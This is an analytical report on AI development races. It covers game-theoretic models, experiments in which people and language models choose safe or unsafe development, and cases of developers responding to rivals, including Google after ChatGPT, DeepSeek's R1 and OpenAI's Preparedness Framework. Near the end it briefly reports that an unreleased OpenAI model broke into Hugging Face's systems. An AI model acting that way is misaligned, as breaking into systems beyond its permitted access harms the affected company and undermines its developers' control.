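Suppose ten reckless firms each have an 80% chance of surviving each stage of development, while a careful firm has a 98% chance. When a firm fails, only that firm closes. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculations based on them do not come from any of the papers.

| | After 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given reckless firm survives | 33% | 11% | 1% |
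| At least one of the ten survives | 98% | 68% | 11% |
| A given careful firm survives | 90% | 82% | 67% |

After five stages, at least one reckless firm is almost certainly still running, even though each had a two-thirds chance of failing by then. If recklessness also makes a firm faster, a reckless firm is almost certainly in the lead. After twenty stages, all the reckless firms have probably failed.

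Whether a firm does better by being reckless depends on the length of the race and the value of second place. Consider a firm with nine reckless rivals, and assume that any surviving reckless firm beats any careful one. In a five-stage race, the firm wins with probability 10 percent if it is reckless and 3 percent if it is careful, but care nearly triples its chance of surviving. Recklessness is therefore the worse choice if a surviving runner-up's business is worth more than about 11 percent of the prize. In a twenty-stage race, the firm wins with probability 1 percent if it is reckless and 60 percent if it is careful, so recklessness is the worse choice even if second place is worth nothing.

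An investor who owns part of all ten reckless firms cares more about the 98 percent than the 33 percent, and so might finance gambles that a founder with only one company would refuse.

The example assumes that firms fail independently. If a single scandal could lead customers to abandon all ten at once, the chance that at least one survives five stages could be as low as 33 percent. It also assumes that nobody replaces the firms that fail. If new reckless firms can cheaply copy the leaders' technology and start near the front, there will still be reckless firms late in a long race, even though individual ones fail along the way.

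### Evolutionary models of the AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies evolutionary game theory to AI developers. In its basic model, two players race through W rounds of development towards a large prize, B. A player that develops safely pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player doesn't pay this cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1. Each round, the players also split a smaller benefit, b, in proportion to their speed.

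Unsafe play carries two risks. With probability p, a disaster wipes out everything an always-unsafe player has earned in the race. In each round, others may also discover the unsafe conduct, in which case the player earns nothing from that round.

A player can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Players compare their earnings with others' and tend to imitate those who earn more. The equations are the same whether a careful firm changes its behavior (matching) or is replaced by a new firm that behaves like the winner (selection), so the model does not distinguish between the two.

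When the prize is close and far larger than the earnings along the way, these are the payoffs for s = 1.5 and p = 0.6, scaled so that two safe players get 1 each:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe player | 1.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In general, an unsafe player gets 2(1 − p)s against a safe rival and (1 − p)s against an unsafe one. Players are collectively better off playing safe if (1 − p)s < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s. Safe play spreads more easily than unsafe play if it earns more in a population split evenly between the two. This requires 3(1 − p)s < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

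With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers earn more if they are all unsafe. Above 0.78, safe play prevails without regulation. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would earn more if they were all safe but unsafe play spreads anyway. From 0.67 to 0.78, the game is an assurance game, because a developer no longer gains by being unsafe against a safe rival. Unsafe play still spreads more easily because a safe player gets nothing when it meets an unsafe one.

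With five teams in each race, the top of the dilemma zone rises to 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team beats all the safe ones.

Conditional safety does not change these thresholds. A conditionally safe player starts copying its unsafe rival in the second round, but in the model the player that was unsafe from the start still gets the whole prize.

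The size of the dilemma zone depends on the assumption that a safe player gets no part of the prize even if disaster ruins its unsafe rival. If the safe player collected the prize in that case, the zone's upper limit for two players would fall from 0.78 to about 0.54. The model also includes only one chance of disaster per race, however many rounds the race lasts, so it leaves out the steady loss of reckless firms that decides the twenty-stage race.

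Another reason safe play does better in a long race is that players care mostly about their earnings in each round when the prize is distant, so speed matters less. A conditionally safe player loses out to an unsafe rival for only one round in a very long series. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of discovery, conditional safety prevails over unsafe play once p exceeds 0.25, although developers would earn more if they were all unsafe until p reaches 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases. But they measure social welfare by the average payoff to developers, and a government that also counted harm to the public could reach the opposite conclusion.

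The players in this model have the same speeds, costs and prizes, face the same danger, and differ only in strategy. None has a risk tolerance in the sense of Polborn's π. The results therefore show how unsafe conduct spreads among similar firms, and only indirectly how a firm with an unusual risk tolerance would fare.

### Unequal positions in a network

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) let players differ in how many others they race against in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. They simulated always-safe and always-unsafe players on several kinds of network. On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, the results were almost the same as in a population where everyone meets everyone. They differed much more on "scale-free" networks, in which most players have few links and a few hubs have very many. In short races on these networks, unsafe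 play was less common across much of the dilemma zone.

The payoffs above suggest that this happens because rivals imitate a successful hub, which lowers the hub's earnings if it plays unsafe and raises them if it plays safe. An unsafe hub earns 1.2 from each safe rival at first, but only 0.6 from each once they imitate it. A safe hub earns nothing from unsafe rivals at first, but 1 from each once they imitate it.

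The benefit nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of links. The benefit therefore depends on firms imitating whichever firm earns the most in total, even if that firm earns no more than others in each market.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some players permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In short races within the dilemma zone, unsafe play fell sharply as they converted these hubs. In long races, converting the largest hub, one player out of a thousand, was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even when developers would have earned more by taking risks. In a population where everyone meets everyone, converting a tenth of the players had very little effect.

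These simulations lend some support to Anthropic's hope that other developers will imitate a prominent careful one. But the leading AI developers nearly all compete with one another, so they are closer to the population in which everyone meets everyone than to one with a few hubs.

### When developers disagree about the danger

A developer can also seem reckless because it has made an honest mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and where any member can take some action alone. Each member estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore happen if even one member overestimates its value by enough. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in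 1859, when many other people could have done so. The rabbits' descendants became one of the country's worst pests.

If each of N members of a group has probability p of wrongly thinking an action beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the action is releasing an AI model whose true value to the world is −1, and developers' estimates of that value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly release the model 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases it rises to about 50 percent with four developers, 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten.

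No developer in this example is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average of the estimates becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines what happens, tends to be further above the truth. Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are not fully independent. Adding another developer therefore raises the danger by less than the formula implies, though shared errors could mislead every developer at once.

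A developer aware of the problem can correct for it by considering what its rivals' restraint implies. In one version of the model, where beneficial and harmful actions are equally common, a lone developer should go ahead whenever it estimates the action's value to be above zero. With two developers, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, an estimate above 1. This correction should appeal to a developer whose judgement differs from its rivals', but not to one that just wants the prize more.

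Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also works in reverse when an action requires everyone's participation. An agreement to pause AI development that needs every leading developer would fail if even one mistakenly thought pausing was harmful. Giving each developer a veto over releases would prevent some bad releases, but it would also let the most pessimistic developer block good ones.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their case against acting alone. The arithmetic is consistent with this objection. If the model's true value is +1 instead of −1, a single developer wrongly holds it back 16 percent of the time, but five developers almost never all hold it back. Independent decisions are valuable when the disputed action is usually good and mistakes are easy to reverse, but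 neither condition is safe to assume for the most dangerous AI systems.

Market losses could eventually remove a developer that is consistently too optimistic, as they remove investors with wrong beliefs in complete markets. But this requires the developer to make repeated mistakes and bear the losses itself, so it offers no protection if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe for everyone.

### Which model AI development resembles

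Dekel and Scotchmer's contest is a poor guide to AI if a company in second place can make good money from slightly older models, because a reckless gamble then puts a valuable business at risk. It is a better guide if the leader takes nearly all the profit, or if the first developer to reach some decisive capability can shut the others out.

The number of dangerous steps before that point matters just as much. A sudden jump in capability would shorten the race, and a reckless firm could win by luck before it suffered a damaging failure. A long series of model generations, each with a chance of such a failure, would favour firms that can stay in the race. Having to finance each new model from the revenue of the last would also favour them, because losses would compound.

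Failures put reckless firms out of business only if those firms bear the losses. Accidents have closed firms in other industries, but an accident that would close an independent start-up might be a minor expense for a developer owned by a large technology company. Investors may also refinance a developer after a failure because they still expect it to win. Harm to people outside the company does not slow its growth unless customers, courts or regulators make it pay.

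One developer can be in both kinds of race at once. If its models leak customers' data, it soon loses business, and it releases models often enough for such losses to add up. A flaw that becomes dangerous only in a much more capable system may do the developer no harm until that system exists. Competition could therefore make developers more careful about everyday failures while rewarding those that neglect rarer and much larger ones.

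## Experiments with people and language models in simulated AI races

In the models described so far, matching and selection follow from assumptions about how players respond to payoffs. Researchers have only begun to test whether people in such a race respond that way. The most direct test is an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which pairs of strangers played the heads of competing technology companies for small sums of money.

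### How the two-player race works

In each round, both participants choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also pays 1.4 currency units more per round, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever has taken more steps at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and the participants split the prize if they tie.

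Only the winner, or both players in a tie, can suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who played Unsafe a third of the time has a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

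The formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han give these average earnings, in currency units, for players who never vary their play:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent there is no dilemma, because a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best by matching the rival's choice, as in an assurance game, and both earn much more if they both choose Safe than if they both choose Unsafe.

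But players can change their move from round to round, and this makes Safe harder to sustain. Any lead wins the race, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, and a single Unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

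### Risk levels and attitudes to risk

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict how often that person played Unsafe.

The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, with no statistically significant difference between them (p = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). That rate is high for the 90 percent group, where a winner who always plays Unsafe loses everything nine times in ten. It also differs greatly from the results of the experimenters' evolutionary model of the same game. In the model, when players strongly imitate high earners, Unsafe play is nearly universal at a risk just below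 60 percent and nearly absent at 90 percent.

The 10 percent group, which the experimenters added later, played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from each of the other two groups is only just significant (p = 0.049 for both), and it may partly reflect who took part. The experimenters recruited the three groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

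To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race. These ranged from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice did not significantly predict Unsafe play, and the estimates had bolder gamblers playing slightly more safely. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is −0.023 for each step up in boldness, with a standard error of 0.031. This null result is fairly informative, because a rough calculation from those figures suggests that the boldest gamblers played Unsafe at most about 5 percentage points more often than the most cautious.

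### Responses to the rival and to falling behind

After finding no support for either hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The patterns they found deserve more caution than confirmed predictions would, because a search through enough possible patterns usually finds something by chance.

The clearest pattern is that people copied their rivals. For someone who had just played Safe and was at an average position in the race, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round was associated with an increase of 0.607 in the log-odds of playing Unsafe (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. For someone who had just played Unsafe, the same regression implies a rise from 50 to 73 percent.

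The pattern is weaker in the analysis that the experimenters had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. There, the coefficient on the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the resemblance between rivals therefore appears as a difference between pairs instead of a reaction from one round to the next. Matching could still explain that difference, since two strangers who quickly settled on a common level would also differ from other pairs, but the size of the reaction remains uncertain. A clearer test would give participants a computer rival whose moves the experimenters set at random.

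The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for this is limited. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of playing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048), which would turn a 50 percent chance into 43 percent. If the regression leaves out participants' first-round choices, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). The effect also depends on the player's own last move (interaction 0.466, p = 0.011). The summed coefficients imply that, among people who had just played Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The title therefore fits people who had just played Safe, especially if their rivals had too, but not everyone who was behind.

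Fear of losing could explain the effect, but so could the rules of the game. A player too far behind to catch up cannot suffer a setback but still earns 1.4 units more from every Unsafe move, and so has no reason to play Safe. A company close to bankruptcy may similarly have little to lose from lawsuits and scandals, but it would still have something to lose from a catastrophe that harmed winners and losers alike.

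Fernández Domingos and Han cite a series of laboratory tournaments, including one by Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka (2010), as evidence that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the reward. Taking more risk when behind can be sensible even for someone who dislikes risk. Suppose a player trails by two points with one round left, and the leader will safely add one. If the player also adds one, they will certainly lose. A gamble with a 20 percent chance of adding four points, and otherwise none, adds fewer points on average but gives the player a 20 percent chance of winning. The leader has no such reason to gamble. According to the same review, people's responses also vary with the rules of the contest, their gender and whether they won or lost before.

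### What the results mean for the argument about reckless rivals

These results suggest that careful players match less careful rivals. People who had been playing Safe often switched to Unsafe after a rival did, although switching exposed them to a risk they could have avoided. In Polborn's model, by contrast, matching does not reduce the careful player's safety.

In the experiment, bold gamblers did not play Unsafe more often than other people. This gives no sign that stable differences in attitude to risk start the spiral, with a few bold people drawing in cautious ones. The spiral could apparently begin between two people of ordinary caution, once either of them made an Unsafe move.

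This result is inconclusive evidence against the argument, partly because the regressions include only each participant's own gamble. In Polborn's model, the bolder of two players determines how both behave, so a cautious player's attitude would reveal little about that player's conduct. A better test would be whether the bolder member's gamble predicts how the pair plays. Even so, bold people should on average belong to more reckless pairs, so there should still be some relationship between people's own gambles and how they play.

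The gamble may also have measured the wrong thing. Someone who likes a coin toss for about a pound may still dislike choosing an option labelled "UNSAFE", and neither attitude necessarily resembles a chief executive's view of a catastrophe. Participants' first moves suggest a disposition that the gamble missed. People who played Unsafe in the first round, before seeing any of the rival's moves, were more likely to play it later (coefficient 0.291, p < 0.05). When the regression controls for the history of the race, the coefficient falls to 0.217 and is only marginally significant.

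*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that reanalysed the data, found that race winners played Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points. The rules guarantee that winners play Unsafe more often, because both players play the same number of rounds and only Unsafe moves bring extra steps. The finding is therefore not evidence of selection for recklessness, which would have to come from players' earnings. When an always-Unsafe player beats an always-Safe one in the 90 percent group, the winner leaves the race with nothing nine times in ten, while the loser keeps about 5 units.

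A more serious limit is that all the risk was private. Participants who played Unsafe could hurt others only by beating them, and they could always avoid a setback by losing. With a weakest-link risk, losing would offer no protection, which might make people quicker to match a reckless rival. Concern for the people they endangered might instead hold them back. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger. Each race also had only two players, who could not talk, make agreements or leave the market.

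### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including both of the original experimenters, ran the same race with seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano; Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Most of these are smaller and cheaper than their developers' best models. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

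Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the Gemini models. The models also differed in how they responded to the risk level. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every level. Gemini 3 Flash played it 100 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 54 percent at the highest. Opus 5 played it in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to what would earn two identical players the most.

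Players with similar averages could play very differently. GPT-5.4-nano was within two points of the human average, but in a statistical forecast of its choices, its rival's last move accounted for only 7 percent of the predictive weight, compared with 48 percent in the forecast for people. Even the forecast for people was weak, with a balanced accuracy of 54 percent, where guessing would score 50. When Pham and colleagues grouped the races into eleven common patterns of play, people produced all eleven, while Opus 5's races all fell into two. Simulations that use copies of one model to represent several companies would therefore probably understate how much the companies differ.

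The study provides little evidence about whether models match their rivals' behavior, because both players in each race were the same model with the same instructions. If both react to the risk level in the same way, they will seem to copy each other even when neither does. For Opus 5, the rival's last move carries 43 percent of the predictive weight, but Pham and colleagues attribute this to the risk level, which determined both players' choices. A race between GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the safest and least safe of the seven models, would be a much better test of how a reckless rival affects a careful one.

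They also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races. These results therefore cannot settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, which theorists dispute.

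Position had no consistent effect either. With no personality in its instructions, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when last, which roughly fits the falling-behind account. When the instructions described a bold executive, the order reversed, with 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for players in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the rules explain this reversal, as they do the record of human winners, because players who choose Unsafe more often are more likely to be in front.

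Those personality instructions had a much larger effect on the models than measured attitudes to risk had on people. The researchers wrote six descriptions of a company executive, from very cautious to very bold. Switching from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, average Unsafe play was between 49 and 62 percent for all six gamble choices. The two results are compatible because the models were instructed how to behave, whereas people's attitudes to risk were measured beforehand. People's gamble choices differed between the common patterns of play (p = 0.001), so attitude to risk may have affected how someone played the race without affecting how often they played Unsafe.

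It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected earnings only 17 percent of the time. Its choices changed when the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with meaningless letters. The seven newer models may understand the game better, but their choices alone do not prove it.

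Little of this carries over to companies run by people. These results would matter more if a developer let AI agents decide how much testing a product needed. The effect of the personality instructions suggests that how much risk such an agent takes could depend heavily on a few sentences written by the company, so a careful developer and a reckless one could get opposite decisions from the same model.

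### Tabletop games with companies and governments

Participants in these races had only two moves to choose from. In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. They can recruit researchers, sign treaties, spy on one another and work in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

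When all research was public, a race between the technology companies almost always developed. Companies trying to build the most advanced AI tended to delay safety work until the end, or to persuade governments to pay for it so that they would not bear the cost alone. The second tactic, which does not appear in the two-move experiments, is what one would expect from players who want safety but will not fall behind to get it.

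Agreements to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly were rare, and at least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke them. The facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from finishing. In the formal models discussed earlier, a trailing developer mostly chooses between cutting corners and giving up, but these players also found sabotage attractive.

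How often racing occurs in these games is weak evidence about real companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act. They also built in something close to a weakest-link risk. When several teams reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, each rolls separately for safety, and one failure spoils the ending for everyone. The three facilitators helped create the game and wrote the account of it with one colleague. They relied largely on memory and had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

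The players, on the other hand, knew more about the subject than most experimental participants do. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and four games were for groups from AI companies. Their choices help show which moves informed people consider when they are losing. But the facilitators' account does not compare teams by risk tolerance, so we cannot tell from it whether the least careful team led the others into the race or they would all have raced anyway.

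## How AI developers responded when a rival released early

Companies rarely explain in public why they shortened a test or brought a launch forward. The best-documented case of an AI developer matching a rival is Google in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because employees talked to reporters and some internal documents leaked.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and by 2022 it had a chatbot called LaMDA. That August it began letting the public try a limited version through an app, but it held back the full one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) gives several of the employees' reasons for holding back, which were mostly risks to Google itself. A chatbot that gave one answer instead of a page of links could make Google liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarized.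 It would also leave less room for advertisements, and a biased answer would bring bad publicity.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than a million people used it in the first five days. By late December, Google was treating it as a "code red" threat to its search business, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended dozens of meetings to prioritize a response, according to press reports summarized by SiliconANGLE (2022). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since 2019, came back that month to review its AI strategy and approve plans, according to Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. An internal memo asked one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", Fortune (2023) reported.

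Google also changed how it reviewed products. A company presentation from this period described a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Teams developing AI would find ways to do their own reviews. The presentation also said that Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. Companies rarely write down that their risk tolerance is changing, and the word makes it hard to see the Green Lane as just a more efficient way of doing the same checks.

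Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. According to Mollman (2023), the speed of the launch surprised Google. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, about six weeks later.

Some of Google's staff objected. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a syndicated investigation based on accounts from 18 current and former workers, reports that one employee who tested Bard before the launch called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. Two employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the launch, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* reports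 that Google also overruled a risk assessment that March. Google said publicly throughout that it continued to test its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

### Would Google have held back anyway?

The sequence of events looks as if Google was matching OpenAI, and the "recalibrate" presentation is better evidence of this. But Google had not decided to keep LaMDA private. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned a full release by the end of 2022. If he was right, ChatGPT may have affected how and when Google launched more than whether it did.

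Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, doubted that safety had ever been the main consideration. She thought Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT gave it one by threatening its core business. Google would still have been matching its rival, but her account suggests that its attitude to harm stayed the same while its reward for releasing a chatbot grew, so its caution lasted only until waiting threatened its business.

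It is also unclear whether OpenAI was the reckless party. Some people in the field argued that the only way to find out what harm a tool does is to deal with the predictable risks and then release it to the public. A Google employee thought OpenAI could "get away with this for now" because it was newer and had "fewer sins to pay for", so the same bad answer would have harmed Google more.

Microsoft's launch is weaker evidence that developers match a rival's early release than the order of launches suggests. Its ethicists and other employees wrote about the dangers of the technology behind a planned chatbot in about May 2022, ten months before Google's reviewers objected to Bard and half a year before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's success may have hurried Microsoft, but the company was already planning a chatbot and knew of the objections to it.

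Meta had released a chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the public found it boring "because it was made safe". In January 2023 Meta employees were circulating memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster. The memos are evidence of pressure to match OpenAI, but not that Meta gave in to it. Meta also had a recent reason to be cautious, because in November 2022 it had withdrawn another AI tool, Galactica, after three days of criticism over biased and inaccurate summaries of research.

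### DeepSeek's R1

A second test came on January 20, 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed close to OpenAI's best public model of that type and was much cheaper to use. A week later Sam Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would deliver much better models and "pull up some releases".

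OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31 and a research agent called deep research on February 2. The o3-mini release followed a schedule OpenAI had announced before R1 appeared, so its timing doesn't show that OpenAI was reacting to R1. OpenAI had said in December that it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January, and on January 17, three days before R1 appeared, Altman said that it was a couple of weeks away.

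Deep research is a more likely example of a hurried release. OpenAI published the product's system card, which describes its safety tests, on February 25, more than three weeks after the first customers got access. The early release was limited to subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan. The delay also does not show that OpenAI did the tests late or skipped any.

Other developers responded to R1 with arguments as well as products. Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the existing trend, and that the United States should tighten export controls on advanced chips. Such controls are meant to limit what a rival can do, which is an alternative to matching it.

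Altman is unusually direct here in admitting that a rival affected OpenAI's timetable, but he does not mention precautions. A company can launch earlier without matching a rival's weaker precautions by working longer hours, moving staff from other projects or releasing fewer features.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

More direct evidence about precautions came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough as OpenAI came under pressure to release models quickly and keep its lead. One person who had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

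OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Four days after the article appeared, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly explained that developers could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so OpenAI had built automated evaluations to "keep up with this faster cadence". It added that experts would continue to carry out deeper tests.

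Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can run in hours and repeat the same questions on every new model, so the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of what the tests can find. But they are less likely to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and the GPT-4 tester's point about two months concerns those dangers. To settle the matter, someone would have to give testers several months with a model that OpenAI had cleared in days, and count the dangers that the short tests had missed.

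The Financial Times' sources blamed competition in general, not a less careful rival. Even if the tests did get worse, their account is therefore only weak evidence that the least careful developer sets the pace.

### Why dates prove so little

AI companies release products so often that some releases will closely follow a rival's by chance. If a company makes one notable release a month on average, at random times, the chance of at least one in the two weeks after any given event is 37 percent. If it averages one every two weeks, the chance is 63 percent. A release soon after R1 could therefore have been a coincidence.

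Companies may also be reacting to the same technical advance rather than to each other. When a new training method makes better models possible, several developers are likely to have new products ready at about the same time, and whichever releases first will appear to have provoked the others.

It is also uncertain which company influenced which, because a company can act on a rumour before its rival launches anything. A plan that predates the rival's move, such as the one for o3-mini, is evidence that the company wasn't responding to it, whereas some internal documents give the rival as the reason for a decision, as Google's memo about ChatGPT did. Such documents reach the public mainly through employees who are unhappy with the decision. Reporters hear less about reviewers who resisted pressure from a rival's release, so the known cases probably overstate how often companies yield to it.

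### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

Since 2025, some companies' written policies have stated in advance when a rival's conduct may change the company's own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, has such a clause under the heading "Marginal risk". The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In each area it defines a High level of capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level that could open new ones.

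The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that it:

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

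The last condition could allow a large drop in precautions. In the earlier example, company A's precautions left a 1 percent chance of disaster and company B's left 10 percent. If A relaxed to 9 percent, it would still be more protective than B, but the total risk would rise from 10.9 to 18.1 percent if the two companies' risks were independent. Under a weakest-link risk, the total would stay at 10 percent. The second condition is therefore the real restraint, and whether OpenAI meets it depends on which kind of risk it believes it faces.

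OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes that judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint the group's members and can decide without it. The board of directors can reverse a decision.

A less noticed passage in the framework covers how the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In each decision, the group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. A reckless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or meeting its conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarize the parts about safeguards.

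As of November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. In September it released Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI justified the release by saying that Astra's own safeguards were sufficient, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development to strengthen them.

The clause may be changed or removed. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra was approaching the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring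 requires about 20 percent extra computing. A less cautious rival without such monitoring would avoid this substantial burden.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached that level before any update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors models from research to release, but no rewritten framework seems to have appeared by then.

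### Anthropic's conditional promises

Under its February 2026 change, Anthropic promises to delay only when its rivals are careful or well behind. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its safeguards by default but may lower them if a rival is reckless.

| | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| What matters about rivals | One has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Whether all those with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or none is close behind |
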